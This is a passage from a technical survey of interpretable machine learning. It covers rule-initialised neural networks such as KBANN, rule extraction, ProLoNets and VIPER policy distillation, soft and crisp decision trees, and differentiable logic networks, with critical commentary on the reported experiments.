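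The second task was to find splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts surplus stretches out of a gene's message before making a protein. The dataset has 3,190 sequences of 60 letters. A quarter contain a junction where a surplus stretch begins, a quarter contain one where it ends, and half contain neither. The rules alone classify 61% of the sequences correctly, and most of their errors are junctions labelled "neither". They find 40% of the junctions where a stretch ends and 3% of those where one begins.

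In *Training Knowledge-Based Neural Networks to Recognize Genes in DNA Sequences*, Noordewier, Towell and Shavlik found that rule-started networks made less than half as many errors as randomly started ones when they had 100 or fewer training examples. With the largest training sets, the randomly started networks did better, with an error rate of 5.5% against 6.4% for the rule-started ones. Towell and Shavlik suggest two reasons. The splice-junction rules are sparse, and they may keep the network from reaching a solution very different from the one the rules describe. Sparse rules could explain why the rule-started networks lost their advantage, but hardly why they did worse. The rule-started network also had 12 hidden units that training could adjust, while the randomly started one had 24.

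### Which part of the head start helps

KBANN gives a network both a layout and starting weights. To separate their effects, Towell and Shavlik built copies of the promoter network with the same layout but random weights. The copies made more errors than the KBANN networks and needed more passes through the training data. They were also slower to train than ordinary networks, so the layout alone did not speed up training. Towell and Shavlik claim that KBANN is efficient in the number of examples it needs.

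Another experiment tested whether the rules help only by identifying the right features. The researchers took ordinary networks, linked their hidden units only to the letters that the rules mention, and then added the missing links at random, 5% at a time. With no added links, these networks did worse than fully linked ones. They did better with 5% added and best with 15%, but even then they were significantly less accurate than KBANN. Identifying the right features therefore explains some of the benefit, and the rest appears to come from the combinations of letters that the rules specify.

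To see how accurate the rules need to be, Towell and Shavlik damaged the promoter rules in several ways before building the networks. Adding superfluous conditions did little harm, and KBANN still beat the ordinary network when they added one for every two original conditions. Adding whole random rules also made little difference, since a rule with four random letters matches only one sequence in 256. Deleting rules mattered more, and KBANN kept its advantage only up to about 10% deletions. Reversing conditions did the most harm. With 30% of the conditions reversed, KBANN did worse than a network that started with no rules.

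Bad rules can also stop a network from learning. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, used an artificial task with 432 possible cases, in which a case is positive if exactly two of six conditions hold. They started networks from 15 damaged versions of this rule. Seven versions left the network unable to fit even its training examples, and replacing a single correct condition with an irrelevant one was enough to cause this. An ordinary network learned the task reliably from 47% of the cases. The networks that failed got stuck in poor solutions near their starting points instead of falling back to learning from scratch, as the researchers had hoped they would.

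*On the Informativeness of the DNA Promoter Sequences Domain Theory*, Ortega's short reply to this line of work, found that the promoter rules were better than their 50% accuracy suggests. Ortega dropped the conformation condition, which had weak biological support and which earlier learning systems had discarded. He then counted each remaining pattern as present even with up to two wrong letters. Without training, these looser rules classified 93.4% of the 106 sequences correctly. Allowing one wrong letter gave 73.6%, and allowing three gave 84.9%.

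Picking the best of these figures after seeing all the sequences is itself a form of fitting. Ortega therefore also had a program choose the number of permitted mismatches from training examples alone. On new sequences it was 88.7% accurate after 10 examples and 92.5% after 85. KBANN's accuracy with 80 training examples was also 92.5%, so learning a single number did about as well as adjusting thousands of weights. (The program did benefit from knowing which condition to drop.)

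The DNA experiments are good evidence that approximately right rules help when examples are scarce, but they don't show that a neural network is the best way to use such rules. Both rule sets were too strict, which is the kind of mistake KBANN handles best, so the results may not carry over to rules that are wrong in other ways.

### Turning the network back into rules

After training, the original rules no longer describe the network. Suppose training changes the weights into A to 5.2 for B, 2.9 for C and −1.8 for D, strengthens the links from E and F to 1.3 and 0.9, and leaves the threshold at 6. B and C together still activate A, but D can no longer block them, because 5.2 + 2.9 − 1.8 is 6.3, which is above the threshold. B with either E or F is now also enough, unless D is true. A reader could work out the new rule for this unit by hand because it has only five links, but the promoter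 network has about 3,000.

Towell and Shavlik's extraction method looks for rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions are true". The rule is an AND when M equals N and an OR when M is 1. *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* illustrates the method with a unit Z that has seven incoming links and a threshold of 10.9.

The method begins by grouping links with similar weights and giving every link in a group the group's average. In the example, the links from A, C and F end up at 6.1 and the other four at 1.1. The method then removes groups that cannot affect the answer. The four weak links can be removed because they add up to at most 4.4, which brings one strong link only to 10.5, still below the threshold, while two strong links exceed it on their own at 12.2. The method also removes any group that is not needed for any training example. It then retrains the thresholds with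 the weights held fixed, to correct errors introduced by averaging and removal, and writes each unit out as a rule. Here the rule is "Z if at least two of A, C and F".

The extraction assumes that every unit is either nearly on or nearly off, and that training has not changed what the units mean. If a unit's meaning shifts, the extracted rule will have a misleading name, but Towell and Shavlik found that meanings usually stayed stable. They also describe a penalty for moving weights away from their starting values, which should keep a network closer to its original rules, but they did not use it in the 1994 experiments.

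For promoters, the method extracted nine rules with about as many conditions in total as the original fourteen. An alternative method, which searches for every combination of links that can activate a unit, produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions. Some of the nine rules still take effort to read. One for the region around position −10 adds 3.8 for each match with a four-letter pattern, adds or subtracts 3.0 for certain substitutes, and requires a total above 10. Three matches give 11.4, which is normally enough, but an A in place of the pattern's first letter lowers the total to 8.4, and the rule fails. None of the nine rules uses conformation, which agrees with the biological evidence against it.

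On promoters, the extracted rules did not differ significantly from the networks in accuracy, and they were significantly more accurate than three systems that learned rules without a network. On splice junctions, the extracted rules did slightly better than the networks, probably because removing weak links reduces overfitting. But C4.5, a rule learner that used none of the biologists' knowledge, did about equally well there, so the hand-written rules no longer gave a clear advantage with around 900 training examples.

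The rules gave the same answer as the network on 99% of the training examples for promoters and 93% for splice junctions. Most of this agreement came from examples that the network got right. When the network was wrong, the rules matched its answer only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for splice junctions, so an auditor would learn little from them about the network's mistakes.

### A network that keeps the form of rules

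Later designs keep the model in the form of rules throughout training, so it never becomes a black box. ProLoNets do this for policies that choose actions. Yao, Derksen and colleagues (2021) built such a network for classification in *A Novel Tropical Geometry-based Interpretable Machine Learning Method*. Its rules look like "if x₁ is low and x₂ is high, the case is positive". The network learns where "low", "medium" and "high" begin and end, and a value can belong to each of them to a degree between 0 and 1. Other parameters set how much each concept contributes to each rule, and each rule to each class. A user can read the rules from these parameters after training, or insert a rule before training by setting the relevant parameters high.

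In a rule of this kind, AND must combine degrees rather than plain truths. If x₁ is low to degree 0.8 and x₂ is high to degree 0.6, one could multiply the two and get 0.48, or take the smaller and get 0.6. Multiplication is smooth and suits gradient descent, while the minimum is closer to ordinary logic. Yao and colleagues use a formula that moves between the two:

AND(x, y) = (x^((ε−1)/ε) + y^((ε−1)/ε) − 1)^(ε/(ε−1))

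As ε approaches 1 this becomes the product, and as ε approaches 0 it becomes the minimum. At ε = 0.5 the example gives 0.52. The idea comes from tropical geometry. *An interpretable neural network for outcome prediction in traumatic brain injury*, a study that uses the same network, describes tropical geometry as algebraic geometry with the maximum or minimum in place of addition, and addition in place of multiplication. Training starts with ε at 0.99 and gradually lowers it. On an artificial task with 400 cases, lowering ε to 0.2 in this way gave 96.1% accuracy, while fixing it at 0.2 from the start gave 78.6%.

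Yao and colleagues tested flawed starting rules on only 50 artificial cases, whose true classes followed five known rules. They started the network from one rule at a time. In the table, AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Starting rule | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None (random start) | 64% | 0.69 |
| One of the five correct rules | 67–73% | 0.66–0.74 |
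| A needed condition left out | 68% | 0.69 |
| "Low" where "high" is correct | 70% | 0.65 |
| An irrelevant condition added | 75% | 0.74 |

Training corrected the rule with the irrelevant condition, a high value of x₇. In the trained network, x₇ no longer contributed. Yao and colleagues also report that starting from this rule helped the network learn one of the other rules. They conclude that even inexact knowledge helps, but the results support this only weakly. Each test set had ten cases, so the whole range from 64% to 75% is a difference of about one case per test. A flawed rule also scored higher than all the correct ones, which suggests that chance played a large part. The rule with the reversed condition raised accuracy but lowered AUC. This fits the KBANN finding that reversed conditions are the most dangerous, though the difference is too small to confirm it.

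The same network was then tested on a real task, identifying patients with advanced heart failure who should be considered for a transplant or a mechanical pump. It started from five approximate rules supplied by cardiologists. Each rule combined a weakly pumping heart with another sign, such as low oxygen use during exercise or a short distance walked in six minutes. Compared with a random start, the rules raised the share of eligible patients found from 50% to 65% and AUC from 0.73 to 0.75. Accuracy fell slightly, from 73.5% to 71.8%.

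Almost all the trained network's rules kept the cardiologists' basic pattern of a weak heart plus a sign of limited physical capacity. Training also added walking speed, a recognised measure of physical capacity that none of the five original rules included.

Comparisons with other models on this task are hard to interpret. A random forest, a large ensemble of trees, had a higher AUC of 0.83 but found less than 1% of the eligible patients. The data split may explain this. In the training data, all the eligible patients came from one registry and all the ineligible ones came from another, but the eligible patients in the test set came from the second registry. A flexible model could therefore do well in training by learning to tell the registries apart, and would then reject nearly everyone in the test. Rules from cardiologists may have helped by directing the network towards medically relevant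 differences, but the experiment did not test this.

### Newer rule learners

*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) re-examines the effect of incomplete or wrong rules, with both good and insufficient training data. Its rules come from a decision tree fitted to the training data, and a software tool inserts them into a three-layer network. Because these rules contain no outside knowledge, the design can measure how well a network tolerates bad rules, but not how much an expert's experience would help.

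Interpretable classifiers that learn their rules from data have meanwhile become much stronger. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026) found that, in rule learners trained by gradient descent, many short rules, with a few that combine features, work at least as well as long rules. It introduced FLARE, which searches for short fuzzy rules and adds up their weighted votes for each class. On two large collections of datasets, FLARE was significantly more accurate than every other rule learner tested and about as accurate as a random forest, but less accurate than the best boosted ensembles. The study did not measure whether people understand the rules, whether repeated training produces the same ones, or what expert rules would add to FLARE. Classifiers started from expert rules now have stronger competitors than the randomly started networks of the 1990s.

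## Decision policies started from human rules or a trained network

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy determines its action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward.

An untrained agent acts roughly at random, and in a complicated task it may never earn a reward. A person who knows the task can often write a rough policy as a few if-then rules. If a network already performs the task well, an engineer can instead train a readable policy to imitate the network.

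### From a person's tree to a trainable policy

Silva and Gombolay (2019), in *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, introduced ProLoNets (Propositional Logic Nets), which do for policies roughly what KBANN did for classifiers. A person first writes a decision tree. Each test in it becomes a unit with a threshold c and a list of weights w, one for each number in the state x. The unit's output is

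D = σ(α(w · x − c))

where σ is the logistic function, as in KBANN. The number α sets how sharply the output rises from 0 to 1 around the threshold. It starts at 1, which leaves the agent some uncertainty and so some room to explore, and training can then change it.

Each leaf becomes a list with a 1 for the action the person chose and a 0 for every other action. To get the probability of reaching each leaf, the network multiplies the outputs along the path to it, using 1 − D wherever the path takes the "false" branch. It multiplies each leaf's list by that probability, sums the results, and applies a softmax to get the probability of each action.

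In the cart-pole task, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced. The state has four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Suppose a person writes, "If the cart is right of centre, move left; otherwise, move right." The rule's single test gets weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and a threshold of 0, and the leaves are (1, 0) for left and (0, 1) for right. In the state (2, 1, 0, 3), the test outputs σ(2) = 0.88, so the weighted sum of the leaves is 0.88 × (1, 0) + 0.12 × (0, 1) = (0.88, 0.12).

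Silva and Gombolay give 0.88 as the probability of moving left, but this omits the softmax in their definition, which would lower it to 0.68. With the softmax, an untrained ProLoNet could never choose left with a probability above 0.73, however far right the cart was. In their largest task, which has 44 actions, the action the person recommended would have a probability of at most 0.06. It is unclear from the paper which version the experiments used, and therefore how closely an untrained ProLoNet follows the rules it starts from.

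A tree with only a few tests may be too small to express a good policy, so ProLoNets can add tests during training. The program also trains a deeper copy of the tree that replaces each leaf with a random test and two random leaves. Only the original tree chooses actions, so the random parts can't interfere with the person's rules. After each episode (one complete attempt at the task), the program compares the leaves' entropy, which measures how evenly a leaf divides its weight among the actions. If a leaf's entropy is more than 0.1 above the combined entropy of the two leaves that would replace it, the program adds the new test and its leaves to the original tree.

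For example, a leaf that gives left and right 0.5 each has an entropy of 0.69. If the deeper copy has learned the leaves (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95), their entropies add up to 0.40, and the tree grows. (Silva and Gombolay's own example uses 0.9 and 0.1. Those entropies add up to 0.65, which is too close to 0.69 to pass.)

### What the starting rules contributed

For the first experiments, one of the two researchers wrote the rules. In Lunar Lander, the agent must land a small spacecraft gently. In Zerglings, a mini-game in the strategy game StarCraft II, three soldiers explore a map, gaining a point for each enemy they kill and losing a point for each soldier who dies. The table shows average cumulative reward in thousands. To damage the rules, the researchers reversed the sign of a random share of the weights, thresholds and leaf values.

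| Task | Expert rules | Expert rules, no growth | Random start | 5% reversed | 10% reversed | 15% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 449 | 415 | 401 | 426 | 369 | 424 |
| Lunar Lander | 86 | 49 | 55 | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| Zerglings | 8.9 | 8.8 | −1.3 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 4.1 |

The rules mattered most on Zerglings, the hardest of the three tasks, where a random start ended with a negative score and even the damaged rules scored 4.1 to 5.9 thousand. On cart-pole, a random start did nearly as well as the expert's rules. The margins of error on Lunar Lander are wide (±33 for the expert rules), so the apparent benefits of the rules and of growth are both uncertain. Writing good rules also took some trial and error. On Zerglings, a tree with seven tests let the soldiers drift apart and die, and one with 15 tests had them walking around while the enemy overran them.

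The strongest result comes from the full game of StarCraft II. The state had 193 numbers, and the 44 actions were high-level commands such as "attack" or "build pylon". The starting tree had only ten tests. Training raised the ProLoNet's win rate from 14.1% to 100% against the easiest built-in opponent, from about 11% to 100% and 82.2% against the next two levels, and from 10.7% to 26% against the "hard" one.

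No other agent won a game, even against the easiest opponent, after 5,000 episodes. Two of these agents had access to the same human rules. LOKI trains an ordinary network to imitate the rules and then switches to reinforcement learning. DJINN uses the tree to lay out a network but leaves the tests to be learned. Their failure suggests that having the rules in the starting weights matters. However, LOKI had apparently failed to learn the rules, because the untrained ProLoNet won more than a tenth of its games and a network that imitated the rules well should have won some too. The comparison therefore doesn't show what reinforcement learning could do after successful imitation. On Zerglings, LOKI did match the rules but failed to improve on them.

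### Rules from people without training

Silva and Gombolay also asked 15 people, mostly computer science students, to write policies for two drones tracking two wildfires in a simulator. Each participant built a tree from ready-made actions and tests, such as whether a fire was to the west. The reward was the negative distance between drones and fires, so values closer to zero are better.

Before training, the median reward was −23 for the participants' trees and −87 for randomly started ProLoNets. After training, the medians were −7.9 and −52. Both differences were significant in a paired Wilcoxon signed-rank test (p < 0.001 before training and p = 0.011 after). Training also significantly improved the participants' policies (p < 0.01). Even without training, their trees did better than the trained agents that had started at random, which were the best of the alternatives.

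The participants' rules were far from perfect. One participant, describing a finished tree, seems to have had the drone move east when its target was to the west. Training didn't fix every policy either. The interquartile range (the spread of the middle half) was 29 after training, several times the median's distance from zero. The menu of tests also helped participants considerably, because the researchers had already decided which features of the situation mattered.

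Building a tree from menus doesn't suit everyone. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees*, Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2021) trained a network to translate ordinary English into starting trees. They paid online workers to build 400 trees for a taxi driver or a car on a highway, and then to describe each tree in their own words. The descriptions were typically 80 to 90 words long. The network reproduced the entire tree for 86.30% of the taxi descriptions and 80.38% of the highway ones.

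These figures may be too high. The researchers added automatic paraphrases to the dataset before dividing it, so the network may have trained on one version of a description and been tested on another. They also acknowledge that people who have just built a tree are likely to write sentences that follow its structure.

The translated trees had only a small effect on reward:

| Starting point | Taxi, start of training | Taxi, best | Highway, start of training | Highway, best |
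|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree from language | 4.04 | 8.79 | −1.28 | 10.00 |
| Random tree | 3.45 | 8.26 | −1.49 | 9.81 |
| Ordinary network | 0.80 | 8.22 | −3.79 | −0.36 |

The top row averages the best five of 10 to 15 trees, which alone could explain its lead over random trees. The differences between the two kinds of tree on the highway task are also within the margins of error. Random trees learned both tasks well, which left little room for a head start to help.

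An earlier version of the work, *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, includes a study of how well 231 people understood a driving policy in different formats. People shown a tree predicted significantly more of the car's actions than those given a description, but people rated a simplified description as more useful. Participants with little computing experience also made better predictions from the simplified description than from the tree.

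### Imitating a trained network

Distilling a policy has a difficulty that distilling a classifier does not, because each action affects which states come next. If a tree learns only from states that the network reaches, one small mistake may lead it to a state missing from its training data, where it is likely to make a worse mistake.

An earlier algorithm called DAgger solves this by collecting examples from the states the student visits. The network plays first, and the algorithm fits a tree to its choices. Then the tree plays, and the algorithm records what the network would have done in every state the tree reaches. It adds these examples to the earlier ones, fits a new tree to all of them, and repeats.

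Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, added a measure of how much each state matters. Their algorithm, VIPER, gives a state s the weight

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

Here V(s) is the total future reward if the teacher acts from s onwards. Q(s, a) is the total if the agent takes action a once in s and the teacher then takes over. The minimum is over all actions, so the weight is the most reward the agent can lose by taking a single wrong action in s.

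Suppose a cart-pole game gives one point per step and has 150 steps left. If the pole is upright, the teacher can recover from a push in either direction, so V and the lowest Q are both 150 and the weight is 0. If the pole is about to fall, the right push may still earn 150 points while the wrong one earns 1, so the weight is 149. VIPER draws its training examples from the pool in proportion to these weights, so the tree uses its limited number of splits on the states where a mistake loses many points. If the teacher supplies only probabilities for its actions, VIPER uses their logarithms in place of Q. This works only to the extent that the teacher favors some actions over others most strongly in the states where a mistake loses the most points.

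Bastani and colleagues use a simple example to show that fidelity, or agreement with the teacher, can be a poor guide to performance. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The teacher walks left and turns off just before the end to collect the largest reward. A student that always walks left differs from the teacher only at the turn, but gets nothing because it misses it. A student that always walks right collects a reward nearly as large at the other end, yet fidelity would rank it lower because it differs from the teacher almost everywhere.

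They also prove that, for some kinds of student, weighting by cost gives a better bound on how far the student falls short of its teacher. This bound grows in proportion to the length of the game, while DAgger's can grow with the square of the length. The proof doesn't cover decision trees, so the evidence for VIPER itself is experimental.

On the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes that got the maximum score of 21, as its teacher did. The inputs were the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle instead of the screen image. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. On a version of cart-pole in which the cart also had to move right, a tree with a single test earned the maximum reward. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, a tree of 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

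Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a computer could check. They extracted a 31-node tree from a network trained to play a simplified Pong, then used an automatic solver to look for situations in which the tree would lose. The tree had played perfectly in 50 test games, but the solver found that the paddle could swing back and forth and miss a ball that started near the edge. They added one test at the top of the tree, and the solver then proved that the corrected tree never loses. The original network did not fail in that situation, so extracting the tree had introduced the fault.

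Hundreds of nodes are too many for human readers. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a person can trace a single decision through a deep VIPER tree but can't realistically work out its choices by hand. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees don't make the best possible trade-off between size and performance. In *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees* (2024), VIPER needed more than 1,300 leaves on Lunar Lander to approach the reward of a directly trained tree with 32 leaves. But the smaller tree is less readable than its size suggests, because each of its tests can combine several features.

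A student also tends to inherit its teacher's weaknesses. When Bastani and colleagues checked whether their cart-pole controllers would settle at the centre, neither the network nor the tree copied from it was stable. Both had earned the maximum reward, but the reward only required the pole to stay up. They obtained a stable tree by replacing the teacher with a classical controller computed from the system's physics.

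### Soft trees and crisp trees

A trained ProLoNet is not yet a readable tree, because training can give every test a weight for every feature and each decision blends all the leaves. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the usual way to convert such a "soft" tree into a "crisp" one. Each test keeps only the feature with the largest weight, rescales its threshold to match, and outputs yes or no instead of a gradual value. Each leaf keeps only its highest-weighted action.

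Converting a soft test to a crisp test on a single variable can reverse a decision. Suppose training has produced a cart-pole test that favours "yes" when 0.6 × angle + 0.5 × angular velocity is above zero. The pole is leaning right, with an angle of 0.1, but swinging back to the left, with an angular velocity of −0.3. The sum is 0.06 − 0.15 = −0.09, so the soft test slightly favours "no", with an output of 0.48. The crisp version keeps only the angle, which is above zero, so it returns "yes" with complete certainty, ignoring that the pole is already swinging back.

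Researchers have disagreed about how much converting a trained policy to a crisp tree harms it. The earlier version of Tambwekar and colleagues' paper cites the 2019 work as showing that conversion need not reduce the policy's quality. Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), whose team includes Silva and Gombolay, argue instead in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* that the crisp tree is inconsistent with the policy that training produced and can perform worse.

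In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) measured the loss on five standard control tasks. They also copied networks into small trees with a simplified form of VIPER, which they found performed about as well as the full algorithm for trees this small. The table gives average reward over 25 test episodes, and higher is better.

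| Task | Network | Tree copied from network, depth 5 | Tree copied from network, depth 8 | Soft tree | Soft tree made crisp | Crisp tree trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 | 128 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −97 | −75 | −77 | −205 | −80 |
| Lunar Lander | 241 | −197 | −150 | −124 | −221 | −57 |
| Mountain Car | 95 | 97 | 96 | −4 | −10 | 94 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −1,251 | −854 | −310 | −1,343 | −323 |

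The soft trees were nearly as good as the network on cart-pole, Acrobot and Pendulum, but making them crisp ruined their policies. Copying a network into a tree worked on Mountain Car, where the simple rule of accelerating in the direction the car is already moving is enough, but failed badly on Lunar Lander and Pendulum.

The last column shows SYMPOL, Marton and colleagues' own method. Throughout training, every test in the tree uses one feature and gives a yes or no whenever the agent acts, so readers see exactly the policy that earned the reward. Rounding to yes or no normally leaves gradient descent with no signal, so the method ignores the rounding when it computes gradients. The trees had about 50 nodes on average, compared with 60 and 292 for the two sizes of copied tree.

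SYMPOL still scored about 300 points below the network on Lunar Lander, so some of the gap between trees and networks remains even without conversion, probably because small trees that test one feature at a time are badly suited to the physics of landing. On a grid world with lava, the directly trained tree averaged 0.95, the network 0.76, and the copied tree of depth five 0.46, so using the network as a teacher would have been a handicap there. Copying also saves no time unless the network already exists, since SYMPOL took less than 30 seconds to train for a million steps, about as long as the network.

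Marton and colleagues also found a flaw in an agent by reading the tree that was its policy. The agent always reached the goal in another grid world, but the tree showed that it had only learned to follow the wall and not step into lava. The agent got stuck when they moved the goal or the lava. They retrained it with random positions, and the new policy solved the varied versions too. If the tree had been an imperfect copy of a network, a reader couldn't have told whether the flaw was in the network or in the copy.

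Other methods also avoid the conversion. Paleja and colleagues also keep the tests crisp during training, but put a short linear formula in each leaf so that the tree can output continuous quantities such as a steering angle. In simulated driving, their trees matched the alternatives or outperformed them by up to 33%, with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than deep networks. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) improves a crisp tree step by step with standard tree-fitting heuristics, without a soft tree or a teacher. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), which also covers SYMPOL, says that existing methods still usually obtain their trees by converting a finished policy, with the same risk of loss.

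### Searching for a policy without a teacher

For small enough problems, the best small tree can be found without a teacher or gradient descent. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2025) does this by running candidate trees in a simulator. The algorithm works without access to the simulator's inner workings, but the simulator must be deterministic, so that the same action in the same state always has the same result. The user chooses the possible thresholds in advance, whereas McTavish and colleagues took theirs from a reference ensemble.

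With P possible tests, A actions and n tests in the tree, there are P^n × A^(n+1) trees of any given shape. The algorithm avoids running most of them by examining what happened in earlier runs. Suppose a tree tests whether a value is at least 1, and the lowest value that passed the test during the run was 2.3. Raising the threshold to 2 would not have changed any decision, so the algorithm skips that tree and tries a threshold of 3 next. It also stops a run as soon as the tree can no longer beat the best one found so far, and neither shortcut can discard the best tree.

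For cart-pole trees of depth two, this reduced the number of trees the algorithm had to run from 2.2 million to 49,000, and the time from 3.1 seconds to 0.2. With 100 starting positions instead of one, the search took 1.3 seconds. Larger searches were slower and less predictable. At depth three, cart-pole took about 24 minutes on average with ten thresholds per feature, but less than five with 20, because the finer thresholds let the algorithm find a perfect tree sooner.

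The search guarantees the best result for the chosen thresholds, tree size and starting states. If it finds no adequate tree, none exists within those limits. Imitating a teacher policy can't show this, because a poor tree may result from a bad teacher, inaccurate copying or the size limit. The guarantee doesn't cover other starting states, and the method can't yet handle random events or continuous actions. Demirović and colleagues did not compare their trees with VIPER's, arguing that the two methods solve different problems.

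The computation needed for the search grows exponentially with the size of the tree, which rules the search out for tasks like the full game of StarCraft II. Even if each of the 193 inputs had only one possible threshold, about 10⁴¹ trees would have the same shape as the ten-test tree that Silva and Gombolay wrote by hand.

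## Trees, additive models and logic networks trained on a black box's outputs

Distilling a classifier is simpler than distilling a policy, because the student's predictions don't affect which cases come next. The hard part is showing that a student trained on the teacher's outputs is better than one trained on the correct labels alone.

### Soft trees and ordinary trees

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, built a tree that gradient descent can train, so that it could learn from soft labels directly. Each node computes the probability of sending an input x to the right:

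p = σ(β(w · x + b))

σ is the logistic function, w holds one weight per input feature, b is a constant and β sets how sharp the decision is. Each leaf holds a set of class probabilities that are learned in training and are the same for every input. The design resembles a ProLoNet, but the prediction comes only from the leaf that the input is most likely to reach, so a single path explains the prediction. Averaging over all the leaves was slightly more accurate, but then every explanation would have to include every node.

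The loss for one training case is the cross-entropy between the target and each leaf's probabilities, weighted by the chance of reaching that leaf. (The printed formula also takes the logarithm of a negative number, so this follows the description in words.) Suppose one leaf gives probabilities of 0.9 to "3" and 0.1 to "8", and its neighbour gives the reverse. For an image with the plain label "3", the cross-entropies are 0.11 and 2.30. If the teacher's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 replace the plain label, they are 0.54 and 1.86. The difference between the two cross-entropies, which determines how strongly training pushes the image towards the first leaf, falls from 2.20 to 1.32. Ambiguous images therefore have less influence on where the tree splits.

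During training, a node may start sending almost all inputs to one branch. The logistic function is nearly flat there, so the gradient is close to zero. Frosst and Hinton added a penalty for using the two branches unevenly. They halved its strength at each level down the tree, because an uneven split may be appropriate near the leaves.

They tested the trees on recognising handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), predicting the outcome of a Connect-4 game from the board, and recognising capital letters from simple numerical measurements.

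| Dataset | Depth | Tree trained on labels | Tree trained with teacher | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 8 | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect-4 | 8 | 78.63% | 80.60% | not reported |
| Letters | 9 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

The teacher added two to three percentage points each time, which closed about half of the gap to the network on digits and a sixth of it on letters. The results don't include a measure of variation between runs.

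These trees are only partly readable. The digit tree has 255 nodes, each with a weight for every one of the 784 pixels. A node's weights can be viewed as an image, and some of these images make sense. In a smaller tree, one node separates 3s from 8s by checking for ink in the two places where closing the ends of a 3 would make an 8. The top node of the Connect-4 tree separates games played at the edges of the board from games played in the centre. But following one digit through the 255-node tree means interpreting eight such images.

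Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018), in *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*, used ordinary decision trees, which test one feature at a time. They trained each tree to predict all of the teacher's logits at once instead of the class label. The algorithm picks the split that makes the logits within each branch most alike, measured by squared distance from their average. Each leaf stores its average logits, and the tree predicts the class with the highest average. They trained the comparison trees on the original labels and chose splits by Gini impurity, a standard measure of how mixed the classes in a branch are.

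| Maximum depth | Digits, labels | Digits, logits | Connect-4, labels | Connect-4, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 66.4% | 71.2% | 68.2% | 69.4% |
| 8 | 79.1% | 81.3% | 67.5% | 70.7% |
| 10 | 84.5% | 86.6% | 70.4% | 73.4% |
| No limit | 87.4% | 88.3% | 77.6% | 79.1% |

Liu and colleagues also trained plain trees with entropy as the splitting criterion. At each depth from six to ten, the tree trained with the teacher scored 0.8 to 3.2 points higher than the better of the two plain trees. The Connect-4 scores are less impressive than they look, because always predicting a win for the first player would be right 65.8% of the time.

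At depth eight, the soft tree was more accurate than the ordinary one by about 15 points on digits and about ten on Connect-4. The two projects used different teachers and training methods, but both gaps are far larger than the gains from distillation. Accuracy here depends more on how much each node can compute than on what the tree learns from.

### Logic networks

*Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks* (Yue and Jha, 2024) introduced the differentiable logic network, a classifier built from operations such as AND and OR. The first layer turns numerical features into yes-or-no tests with learned thresholds. Each unit in the layers above takes two yes-or-no inputs and applies one of the 16 possible logical functions to them. A final layer counts how many of the units connected to each class are on.

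Gradient descent can't choose directly between AND and OR, so during training each unit computes a weighted mixture of functions on values between 0 and 1. For inputs a and b, AND can become the product ab, and OR can become a + b − ab. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.2, these give 0.18 and 0.92, and a unit that weights AND at 0.7 and OR at 0.3 outputs 0.40. Each unit also learns weights for the earlier units it might take as inputs.

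Training alternates between two phases. The first holds the connections fixed and adjusts the thresholds and the mixture of functions in each unit. The second keeps only the most heavily weighted function in each unit and adjusts the connections. At the end, every choice becomes definite, so the final network consists only of logic.

The mixtures also weaken the gradients used in training. If a unit weights all 16 functions equally, its output is always 0.5, because half of the functions return 1 for any pair of inputs. No gradient then passes through it to the layers below. Once some functions outweigh others, the gradient gets through but still shrinks at each layer. Suh and Jha limited each unit to eight functions and eight possible connections, partly to reduce this problem.

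Suh and Jha argue that soft labels also help because a single correct answer gives a sparse error signal at the final layer, while the teacher's probabilities give a denser and better-scaled one. This argument is plausible but incomplete, because ordinary cross-entropy already sends a correction to every class, and soft labels change only the size and balance of those corrections. The layers below weaken both signals by the same factors. In a two-class task there is only one wrong answer, so soft labels add only the teacher's confidence. Suh and Jha did not measure the gradients, so their accuracy results are the only test of the argument.

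Those results are balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies within each class) on 20 public datasets, with a conventional neural network as the teacher for each. Suh and Jha tried four variants of distillation. The joint search selected the distillation weight α and the temperature T together with the network's layout. The grid search kept the layout of the best network trained without a teacher and tested 25 combinations of α and T. The other two variants each used the teacher in only one training phase. The table compares each variant with a logic network trained without a teacher, and the last column averages the differences across datasets.

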